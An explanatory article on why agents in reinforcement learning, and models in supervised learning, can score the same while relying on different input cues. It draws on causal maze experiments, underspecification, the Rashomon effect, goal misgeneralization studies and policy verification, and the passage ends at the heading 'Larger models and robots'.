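# What equal returns leave unsaid: how agents with the same score can rely on different inputs

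## What does an agent's return measure, and what is a dependency?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen or the readings of a robot's sensors, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and the next observation. One run from start to finish, such as a game or a trip through a maze, is called an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Today it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that the agent collects more reward.

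Researchers mostly compare agents by how much reward they collect, but two agents can collect the same amount while relying on different inputs. In a maze, one agent may head for the object that carries the reward, while another heads for whichever end the type of floor indicated during training. Both reach the reward as long as the floor still indicates the end where the object is. When it indicates the other end, the agents go to different places, and a designer who knew only their scores would have no reason to expect this.

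### The return

The return of an episode is the total reward that the agent collects in it, often with later rewards counting for less. Chance usually plays a part, in the environment or in the policy itself, so the performance score is an average over episodes, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t}\right]$$

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected return. An episode has H steps, t counts them from 0, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally; at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. 𝔼 with the subscript π is the average over all the episodes that can arise when this policy acts in this environment, each weighted by its probability. An evaluator estimates this average by running many episodes and taking the mean of their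 returns.

So J depends on both the policy and the set of situations it faces, and the same policy may have a different J in a different mix of mazes. Observations affect J only through the actions they lead to, and no term in the formula records which part of an observation influenced the action. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have compared algorithms mainly by curves of episodic return or prediction error, and that these curves are not enough to answer harder questions about an agent's behaviour. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* makes a similar criticism of other simple measures, such as episode time and success rates on subtasks.

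### Two agents in a T-shaped maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) quantifies the problem with a very small example. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, walks up the corridor and turns left or right. The floor is either grass or sand. A pill lies at one of the two ends, and the episode stops when the agent reaches either end. The pill gives a reward of 1 in the code for these experiments, Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, so without discounting the expected return is the probability that the agent ends up at the pill.

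The researchers trained two agents. Agent A met only mazes in which the floor gave away the pill's side, because one floor type always went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. Agent B met all four combinations. (The paper's prose pairs sand with left and grass with right. The code has it the other way round, grass with left and sand with right, and only that pairing fits the paper's own results, so the prose has most likely swapped the labels. The figures below follow the code.)

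To test the agents, the researchers first observed each one in mazes where the floor and pill agreed. They then used interventions, usually written do(X = x), which set a feature to a chosen value instead of observing how it happens to vary. In one set of runs, they decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end before releasing the agent. In a separate set, they did the same with the floor. They based the estimates on 1,000 runs.

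| Situation | Agent's choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill happens to be on the left | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill happens to be on the right | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter sets the pill to the left | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter sets the pill to the right | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter sets the floor to grass | left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Experimenter sets the floor to sand | right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

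The two agents' results are nearly identical in the first two rows and far apart in the next two. A's 0.536 is about what an agent that ignored the pill would get, since the pill now lies on the side that the floor points to in only about half of the mazes. A's choices confirm that it is ignoring the pill rather than finding it less reliably. Every run ends either left or right, so A goes left with probability 0.536 when the pill is on the left and 0.527 when it is on the right, a difference of less than one percentage point. For B the difference is about 99 points. Swapping the floor changes A's probability of going left by about 98 points and B's by about one.

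The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its statistical method pulls every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1, so even an agent that never missed would score a little under 1. The gap is wide enough that neither limitation matters much.

### The adjustment formula

Write T for the end that the agent chooses, R for the side of the reward, and l for left. Let g be the agent's rate of going left on grass when the pill is on the left, and s the same rate on sand. For the agent as observed, Déletang and colleagues compute

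$$P(T{=}l \mid R{=}l) = g \cdot P(\text{grass} \mid R{=}l) + s \cdot P(\text{sand} \mid R{=}l)$$

and for the intervention they use what statisticians call the adjustment formula:

$$P(T{=}l \mid do(R{=}l)) = g \cdot P(\text{grass}) + s \cdot P(\text{sand})$$

Both lines average the two rates g and s, but with different weights. The upper line weights each floor by how common it is among mazes that happen to have the pill on the left. The lower line weights each floor by how common it is overall, because moving the pill by hand doesn't change the floor.

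In the mazes where floor and pill agree, a pill on the left always comes with grass. In the upper line, grass therefore has a weight of 1 and sand a weight of 0, so A's 0.996 is its success rate on grass alone. In the lower line, each floor has a weight of about one half. A's near-perfect rate on grass and near-zero rate on sand then average to about one half. B does equally well on both floors, so the weights don't affect its result.

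The formula still requires an experiment because it contains s, the agent's rate of going left on sand with the pill on the left. That maze never occurs while floor and pill agree, so even a million more ordinary episodes would provide no data on s. Measuring it requires building that maze and running the agent in it.

It also relies on the researchers' causal model, which assumes that floor and pill share a hidden common cause and that this cause influences the agent's choice only through them. If the shade of the walls had also been correlated with the pill, and the agent had used it, adjusting observed data for the floor alone would have given a wrong answer, although moving only the pill would still have given the right one.

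### What counts as a dependency

A cue is any feature of the input that an agent could use to choose its actions: a colour, a position, a sentence in a prompt. A policy depends on a cue if changing that cue alone, with all else held fixed, changes what the policy does. In symbols, split the input into the cue x and everything else, z. The policy depends on the cue if there are two values x and x′ and some z for which

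$$\pi(a \mid x, z) \neq \pi(a \mid x', z)$$

for at least one action a, where π(a | x, z) is the probability that the policy picks a. Agent A depends on the floor. Its dependency is a shortcut, which means that the cue predicts success in training but is not what the task is about.

Holding all else fixed takes some care even in a toy maze. In Google DeepMind's code, the tile that ends the episode lies beneath the pill, so an experimenter who moves the pill also has to move the tile, or the episode will no longer end where the pill is.

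The definition concerns individual inputs, so an average can miss a dependency. For example, an agent might turn left on grass in wide mazes and right on grass in narrow ones, and do the reverse on sand. It would depend on the floor, yet the floor's average effect could be zero. Agent B reaches the pill 99.6% of the time with the floor varying, so the floor can have very little effect on where B ends up. This nearly rules out such a dependency for B, which the small floor effect in the table could not do by itself.

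Correlation between an input and an agent's choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for dependency. In the ordinary mazes, A's choice correlates almost perfectly with the pill's position, but A hardly depends on the pill. A does depend on the floor, yet someone who tested A only on grass would find no correlation between floor and choice, because the floor never varied.

Importance scores are easier to confuse with dependencies, because they give a number for each feature and people read it as "what the agent uses". The number's meaning varies with the method. The saliency maps that Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* measure how much a small change in each input feature would alter the network's output. They can miss the effect of a larger change, such as swapping grass for sand, because the output can stay the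 same under small changes around each of two values and still differ between them. *BXRL* (2026) discusses SVERL-P, which splits the expected return into a contribution from each feature by comparing how well the agent performs when its policy may use only some of them. Such a score can be zero for a cue that changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose two routes to the goal are equally long, and the agent takes the upper one when the wall is blue and the lower one when it is red. The policy depends on the wall's colour even though the return is the same for both colours. *BXRL* proposes replacing the return with a measure of a chosen behaviour, and a measure of route choice would detect this dependency.

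To attribute a goal to an agent is to claim that it brings about a certain outcome across many situations, whatever cues it uses to get there. In an example from Déletang and colleagues, two rooms each hold a red and a green reward, and one of the rooms' two gates opens at random. The researchers trained one agent to collect red and another to collect green, and used the pair as a reference for judging an unknown agent. After a single episode in which the unknown agent took red, their model gave a probability of 0.996 that it was the red-collecting type, and 0.992 that it would have taken red if the other gate had opened.

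The researchers could conclude this much from one episode because they assumed in advance that only two types existed. The same reasoning would fail in the T-shaped maze. An analyst who allowed only for pill-seekers and pill-avoiders would class agent A as a pill-seeker after any number of ordinary episodes. Some agents fit no single goal. An Alignment Forum post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, describes a simulated mouse whose training mazes always had the cheese in the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Its behaviour presumably depends on where the cheese is, at least in some mazes, but "it seeks cheese" describes only part of what it does.

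### Three ways for agents to be the same

People who call two agents equivalent may mean only that their returns are equal. Such agents can still behave differently in ways that anyone watching the episodes would see. In another of the small worlds that Déletang and colleagues built, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key lies in the room. One agent trained on open and closed doors and collected the reward with probability 0.977. The other trained only on closed doors and collected it with probability 0.991. With the door closed, both almost always picked up the key. With the door open, neither needed the key, but the first agent picked it up about half the time (0.513) and the second nearly always (0.996).

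Under a stricter definition, two agents are the same if they choose the same action in every state they visit. Their episodes and returns then match exactly, so watching more episodes can't tell them apart. Gross and colleagues deliberately built such policies by training several networks, each starting from different random weights, to imitate one expert. They then used a model checker, a program that follows a policy from the start state through every state it can reach and computes the probability of each transition. Some policies were identical in this check but had different saliency rankings. A combination of these policies could outperform the individual ones in changed environments, so they did not all act alike there. Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when one training procedure produces models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently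 elsewhere.

Agents with the same score can differ because one relies on a cue that it produces itself. Déletang and colleagues had two agents walk up a wide corridor after seeing a floor tile that indicated where the reward was. Only one agent's network had a memory layer, but both reached the correct end at least 97% of the time. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each agent over to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 on one side and 0.004 on the other. It had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its own position as a reminder of where to go. In ordinary episodes it was hardly ever at the wrong wall, so this dependency did not show in its score.

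*ReplayLens* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task without a maze. Two networks read a list of records, each pairing an option with a payoff, and had to pick the option with the largest total. One network summed the payoffs for each option, and the other processed the records one after another. Their choices matched on ordinary test sequences. The researchers then shuffled the records, which leaves every total unchanged. In all five trained pairs, the sequential network changed some of its choices and the summing network changed none. A test of inputs and outputs can therefore detect such a difference if it includes inputs outside the usual episodes on which the agents disagree.

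Two agents are the same in the strictest sense if they behave identically on every possible input, including every possible history of observations if they have a memory. Their internal computations may still differ, as when two programs add up a column of whole numbers, one from the top and one from the bottom. Testing inputs and outputs cannot reveal this difference, so an investigator would have to look inside the network. By the definition above, the agents still have exactly the same dependencies, because any change to a cue has the same effect on both. A finite test cannot establish that two agents behave identically on every input, because they may disagree on an input nobody has tried.

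## Why can the return not tell such agents apart?

Agents A and B scored almost the same in the T-shaped maze because the floor and the pill pointed to the same side in every maze of the ordinary test. In any task, if two cues agree in every situation an agent meets, a policy that follows one cue must have the same expected return as a policy that follows the other.

### The argument, step by step

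Each reward in an episode depends on what the agent did in some state, meaning the full situation of the environment at one step. To compute the expected return, it is enough to know how often the policy takes each action in each state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Here r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. The other factor, the occupancy measure, is the average number of times per episode that the policy takes that action in that state, with each occurrence at step t weighted by γᵗ. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) also split the return this way in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

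A policy can affect its occupancy measure only through its actions in the states it reaches. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates a theorem by Puterman that one can reconstruct a policy from its occupancy measure, except in states the policy never reaches, where it may do anything. A proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on the reverse, that two policies which act alike in every visited state have the same occupancy measure.

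Suppose one policy turns to the side that cue x indicates, another turns to the side that cue y indicates, and x and y agree in every state that occurs.

1. Both agents face the same mix of starting states, because the environment sets these.
2. In each of those states the cues indicate the same action, so both agents choose it with the same probability.
3. The environment determines what follows from a given action in a given state, so both agents arrive in each possible next state with the same probability.
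4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends. The two occupancy measures are therefore equal, and so are the returns.

The reward function plays no part in the first three steps, so the result holds for every reward function. A designer could add a bonus for speed or a penalty for touching the walls, and both agents' returns would change by the same amount. Switching from the average to the median, the worst case or the length of the episodes wouldn't help either, since the two agents produce the same episodes with the same probabilities. (For an agent with memory, the same argument works with whole histories in place of states.)

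The argument depends on step 2, which is a claim about the environment. In the ordinary mazes, sand with the pill on the left has an occupancy of zero, so what an agent would do there does not affect the sum.

Returns can also be equal under much weaker conditions, because different behaviour can add up to the same total. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives an example from FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent must also obey a rule: if it ever visits a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One goes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act", so the rule never applies to it. Both paths satisfy the rule and have the same return. To find out whether "reset" mattered, Bacchiani asks whether each path would still satisfy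 the rule if "reset" were impossible to reach, and only the path that avoids "act" would. An observer could tell the two paths apart by watching, and a small reward for visiting "act" would give them different returns, but neither method could separate agents that rely on different cues when those cues always agree.

### When the cues sometimes disagree

Perfect agreement is an idealisation. Let e be the share of episodes that contain at least one state in which the cues indicate different actions. This share is the same for both agents, because they behave alike until the first such state. Their average return over the remaining episodes is also the same; call it m. Let c with subscript x or y be each agent's average return over the episodes with a conflict. Then

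$$J_x = (1-e)\,m + e\,c_x \qquad\qquad J_y = (1-e)\,m + e\,c_y$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$|J_x - J_y| = e\,|c_x - c_y| \;\le\; e\,(G_{\max} - G_{\min})$$

where the bracket on the right is the distance between the highest and lowest returns that an episode can have. If conflicts are rare, the gap is small relative to that range, however badly the shortcut turns out when a conflict does occur.

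The converse of the bound doesn't hold. The gap can be small even when conflicts are common, if the two agents do equally well in them. Multiplying all the rewards by a thousand doesn't make the agents easier to tell apart, because the random variation from episode to episode grows by the same factor as the gap. An evaluator still needs as many episodes as before.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the pill and 0 otherwise. One agent heads for the pill, and the other follows a cue from the floor. Each fails 5% of episodes for reasons unrelated to either cue, such as running out of time. The cues conflict in 1% of episodes, and the floor agent fails all of those.

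The pill agent's return is 0.95. The floor agent's is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The gap is 0.0095, just inside the bound of 0.01. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of episodes per agent is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With these values, each agent needs about 9,000 episodes.

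Only about 90 of those 9,000 episodes contain a conflict. In the rest, the two agents have the same success rate, so those episodes only add noise. An evaluator who suspected that an agent relied on the floor could build a dozen mazes in which floor and pill conflict. The pill agent would have a 98% chance of succeeding in at least ten of them, and the floor agent would succeed in none.

| Share of episodes with a conflict | Pill agent's return | Floor agent's return | Episodes per agent to detect the gap |
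|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | no number is enough |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.949 | about 830,000 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.9405 | about 9,000 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 | about 150 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | about 10 |

The approximation is rough in the last row, where the samples are tiny. When conflicts become ten times rarer, the number of episodes needed rises almost a hundredfold. If the evaluator tests two agents where conflicts make up 1% of episodes and then deploys them where conflicts make up half, agents that looked interchangeable will have returns of 0.95 and 0.475.

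Even an evaluator who ran the 9,000 episodes would learn only that one agent does slightly worse. A third agent might head for the pill but be a little clumsier, failing 5.95% of all episodes. Its return would be 0.9405, the same as the floor agent's. If half the episodes had conflicts, it would still score 0.9405, about twice the floor agent's score.

### Underspecification and structural failure

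The argument also applies to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Each example is in effect a one-step episode, and accuracy replaces return. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues studied the problem in this setting and named it underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In their 2022 version, the term describes the pipeline, the whole procedure for training and validating a model, rather than any single model.

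*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes case studies in which D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of a model, usually changing only the random starting weights. They checked that the versions scored about the same on ordinary test data, then stress-tested each one on something the score did not measure. The systems included image classifiers, medical-imaging models and predictors of clinical risk. Results varied more on the stress tests than on the ordinary ones, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Chance differences in training substantially changed how sensitive language models were to gender information and how sensitive medical-imaging models were to camera type. D'Amour concludes that the ordinary test score does little to constrain such behaviour, and that arbitrary choices made during training often determine it.

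D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the shortcut improves the score on data like the training data. For example, if doctors mark suspicious lesions with ink more often than harmless ones, a mark on a medical image is evidence about the diagnosis, and a classifier that uses it will be more accurate on new images from the same clinics. It will do worse at a clinic where nobody marks lesions.

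With one assumption changed, the invented maze becomes an example of structural failure. Suppose the pill agent's 5% of failures all come from overlooking the pill, while the floor agent, which only has to look down, never fails when the floor is right. If conflicts occur in 1% of episodes, the floor agent scores 0.99 and the pill agent 0.95. An evaluator could detect this difference with about 280 episodes per agent and would then choose the floor agent. If conflicts occurred in half of all episodes, the floor agent would score 0.50.

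In a structural failure, the return does separate the agents, but it ranks them in the wrong order for deployment, and collecting more episodes of the same sort makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice. Requiring the intended dependency then lowers measured performance by four percentage points. Under underspecification, the same requirement does not lower performance, because an equally good agent with the right dependency exists, but the designer cannot identify that agent from the score. The grass-and-sand maze is a case of underspecification, since the floor and the pill predicted success equally well in A's training.

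### The Rashomon effect

The idea is about twenty years older than the word "underspecification". Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His easiest example is a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman prints three as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter.

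Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, starting from new random weights each time, and it settled into 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. D'Amour writes that he noticed only after finishing the 2020 study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

Breiman was mainly concerned with what scientists may conclude about nature from a model that fits. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) presents the Rashomon effect as one of Breiman's key arguments against statisticians who assume a particular model of how the data arose, since they couldn't determine which of many good models was the true one. But the effect also limits the measure Breiman recommends as the most obvious test of how well a model imitates nature, which is accuracy on test data. D'Amour argues that gains in accuracy came from searching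 ever more complex families of models, which contain many more ways to predict well, contrary to the hope that very accurate models would be forced to work the way nature does.

Later researchers call the models that tie a Rashomon set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), who reviewed 80 papers on the subject, define it in *Systemizing Multiplicity* relative to a list of performance measures and a tolerance for each. Two models are in the same set if they differ by no more than the tolerance on every listed measure. They show multiplicity if they also differ by more than a given amount on a measure outside the list. With return as the only listed measure and a tolerance of 0.01, the pill agent and the floor agent of the first invented example are in the same set. Adding the success rate in conflict mazes to the list would separate them.

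The size of such a set is a poor guide to how much its members differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks near the top score than varying the order of the training data, but those networks tended to disagree more in their predictions. The team also found differences in which input features appeared to drive predictions that two networks shared, though they caution that such comparisons don't establish what causes a network's output.

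### Would more episodes, more seeds or confidence intervals help?

Better statistics can help considerably when the cues sometimes conflict. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates each policy's return from 500 fixed starting states. The average has no systematic error, and using the same starting states for every policy makes the comparisons less noisy. In the first invented example, if every unrelated failure hit both agents in the same mazes, their outcomes would differ only in conflict mazes, and somewhat over 800 mazes would be enough instead of 9,000. An evaluator could then look at the mazes where the outcomes differed and might notice the floor.

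If the test had no conflicts, there would be no such mazes to look at. A confidence interval describes how far the measured average could be from the true J for the mix of mazes in the test. As episodes accumulate, the intervals for both agents narrow around 0.95, which is the correct value for both. The floor agent's 0.475 is the J of a different mix, so measuring J more precisely on the first mix doesn't provide an estimate for the second.

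Extra seeds address a different uncertainty, about which training method tends to score higher. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and researchers repeat training with several seeds because one run may be lucky. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), for instance, compares two algorithms on Atari games, with five seeds per game and 95% intervals. *Why2Speak* (2026) argues that comparing training rewards requires this repetition, because many test examples from a single run still amount to one observation of what that reward produces.

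Suppose ten runs produce five pill agents and five floor agents, and the cues always agree in the test. All ten agents have a return of 0.95. The interval across seeds will be narrow even though training produced two sorts of agent, and a reader could easily mistake this for a sign that training reliably produces one.

Combining the agents doesn't remove the problem. Breiman suggested averaging over many competing models, which often improves accuracy and stability. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory models rarely gives the right answer when the data don't show which one is right. In his team's experiments, where stress-test results varied widely, the averaged model could do worse on those tests than the best single model. If six of ten maze agents followed the floor, taking a majority vote would mean following the floor in every conflict maze.

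Testing each of the ten agents in a dozen mazes where the cues conflict, 120 episodes in all, would very probably separate them into five that follow the pill and five that follow the floor.

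## Do agents trained in the same way come to rely on the same inputs?

The even split between pill agents and floor agents was invented. Two research teams have looked for real cases by training large batches of agents and changing only the random seed within a batch. In a maze, the seed determined which cue many of the agents followed. In a taxi simulation, 82 agents behaved identically on the task they had learned, but the five that the researchers studied further behaved differently from one another when the task grew longer.

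### Measuring what an agent prefers

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to explain a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Di Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they tested the agents in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agents usually went to the gem. Agents trained with other random seeds did the same, which suggested that such agents rely more on colour than on shape.

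That test was flawed because the program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with pure colours and no dead ends. Each training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Agents in the same batch had the same goal object and kind of background, and differed only in the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

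The researchers then ran each agent through 1,000 new mazes containing two objects and measured its preference as the share of mazes in which it reached one particular object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes runs over the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so they counted 80% as a full preference. Preference alone can't distinguish a capable agent with no preference from one that moves at random, since either may reach each object first about half the time. They therefore also measured capability, using the average length of an episode. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took about 96.

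The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most agents stayed capable in both tests, so they differed in which object they went to rather than in their ability to reach it.

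### The two halves of yellow

A computer stores a picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. On a black background, a red object does not appear in the green channel, nor a green object in the red one. An agent that had learned to use a single channel should therefore choose as follows.

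| Objects in the maze | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, green line | red line | green line |
| Green line, yellow gem | gem, the only object it can see | sees both; the line has the familiar shape |
| Red line, yellow gem | sees both; the line has the familiar shape | gem, the only object it can see |

On this account, an apparent choice between colour and shape is mostly a by-product of the channel.

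To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. They tested the agents in a maze with a red line and a green line. Each line has one of the two color channels that make up yellow, so an agent's choice shows which channel it follows. The agents split roughly evenly between the lines, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both channels. In a regression across agents, the choice between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

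Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which matches neither column of the table. It may have learned the shape as well as the colour. Another batch of 100 agents learned to reach a red line on black, which shows in only one channel, so the researchers expected no split. Yet when given a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each, and the researchers write that they cannot explain this. The channel probably accounts for much of what the yellow-line agents did, but something else also varies with the seed.

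The backgrounds may explain why Di Langosco's agents had looked so alike. The background textures are not evenly spread over the three colour channels, and the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results when the textures were removed. If the textures favoured the green channel, most agents would have learned through that channel and would hardly have seen the red line.

In the largest batch, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers were looking for oddities in a large set of results, so they could expect to find some, but a strong preference over 1,000 mazes is unlikely to be a fluke. How often training produces such an agent is much less certain, because one case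 in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere up to about 1%. At a rate of one in 512, a team that trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in other mazes to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Afterwards, the agents tended to pursue objects that shared the shape rather than the colour. Each agent had a single seed, so the study does not measure how much the seed matters. Brown and Young also fitted a model with 57 parameters to predict the choices of 298 agents from only the goals each had trained on. The model did much better than guessing, even for kinds of training left out of the fit. This suggests a limit on the seed's influence, because such predictions would have been difficult if chance differences between runs had decided most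 of the choices.

### A hundred copies of one taxi driver

The maze agents behaved differently from one another once the objects changed colour. Gross and colleagues wanted policies that they could prove were indistinguishable by behaviour. In their simulation, a taxi must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations without running out of fuel. The policy receives ten numbers, including the taxi's position, the fuel level and the number of jobs finished. The researchers computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 networks with different seeds to copy its action in every state.

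The model checker compares policies exactly, by following each one through every state that can arise. Comparing test drives would not have been enough. New passengers appear at random after the first job, so the same policy can succeed on one drive and fail on the next. If two policies lead to the same states with the same transition probabilities, they behave identically on this task. The checker also computes the exact probability of finishing five jobs.

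The 100 networks fell into ten classes of identical behaviour. The largest held 82 networks, all of which finished five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 had a lower probability of finishing, and some never finished.

Gross and colleagues ranked the ten inputs for each network in the class of 82, using saliency maps, which measure how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in each input. They print the rankings of the 21 networks that share a ranking with at least one other, and these 21 have nine different rankings. In the last experiment, they raised the number of jobs for five of the 82 networks. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

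| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At seven jobs, the five taxi policies range from certain success to certain failure, and no five-job test could have revealed this difference. The majority vote helps at six and seven jobs but does worse at eight than a policy picked at random. Gross and colleagues also considered a looser combination, which permits any action that at least one of the five policies would take. Some way of choosing among the permitted actions completes even ten jobs with certainty, but a model checker has to find it because the five policies do not determine which permitted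 action to choose.

This is strong evidence that different policies can produce identical behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the policies rely on different inputs. All 21 printed rankings have the same input in first place, the same three (fuel and the taxi's two coordinates) in places two to four, and the same one in fifth place. The rankings differ in the order of those three and in the bottom half.

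The top-ranked input is called "done". If it marks the end of the episode, as its name suggests, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make. In that case, it cannot explain why a taxi turns north at one moment and south at another, and a method that ranks it first is not measuring what guides the taxi's choices.

The researchers also did not trace the later failures to the rankings. If the two tables number the policies in the same way, the rankings of policies 4 and 5 differ only in that the two coordinates are swapped, yet one policy succeeds with probability 0.176 at seven jobs and the other with 0.94. Two other networks have the same ranking as policy 5, and running them on seven jobs would have shown whether networks with the same ranking succeed equally often.

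The count of finished jobs is a more obvious possible cause of the failures. In a longer task, it presumably takes values that it never had in training while the taxi was still driving. All five networks might depend on the count but respond differently to an unfamiliar value. An experimenter could test this by holding the count at 4 during the extra jobs and leaving the taxi's other inputs unchanged. If the failures disappeared, the count would be the cause. Gross and colleagues report no such test.

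### Making models differ on purpose

Retraining with new seeds can also fail to reveal all the inputs that an agent could rely on. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) built images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a digit from a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training all four tiles indicated the same label, so any one of them was enough. In each of four tests, a different tile indicated the label and the others varied at random. A network trained in the standard way had learned the handwritten digit, which was the easiest tile, and ignored the rest. It scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit indicated the label and about 50%, the level of chance, when any other tile did.

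To find the other solutions, the researchers trained several networks together and added a penalty for every pair:

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two networks' outputs for an image x, and the gradient ∇ₓf lists how strongly an output responds to a small change in each pixel. The penalty is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles, for instance because the networks respond to entirely different pixels. Used alone, this penalty mostly produced networks that reacted to isolated pixels, and the best of 1,024 scored only 58% to 67% on the three neglected tiles. The team therefore added a second penalty, which keeps the networks sensitive to the ways real images vary. With both penalties and a final round of tuning, the best of just eight networks reached 91% on house numbers, 81% on clothing and 67% on vehicles. Networks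 trained directly on those test conditions do about as well.

The method uses gradients, as the taxi rankings do, but only to make the networks differ from one another. The evidence for what each network relies on comes from the four tests, which vary the tiles themselves.

Teney and colleagues then used images of tissue that may contain a tumour, with training and test images from different hospitals. They kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final step. With new seeds, accuracy at the test hospitals stayed close to 68.4%. With the penalties, it varied widely in both directions, and the best model in a run reached 81.6% on average. The researchers had to pick the best models by their test results, because accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not show which ones they were. Someone who varied only the seed would have seen nearly identical results and might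 have concluded that the data allowed only one solution.

### Larger models and robots

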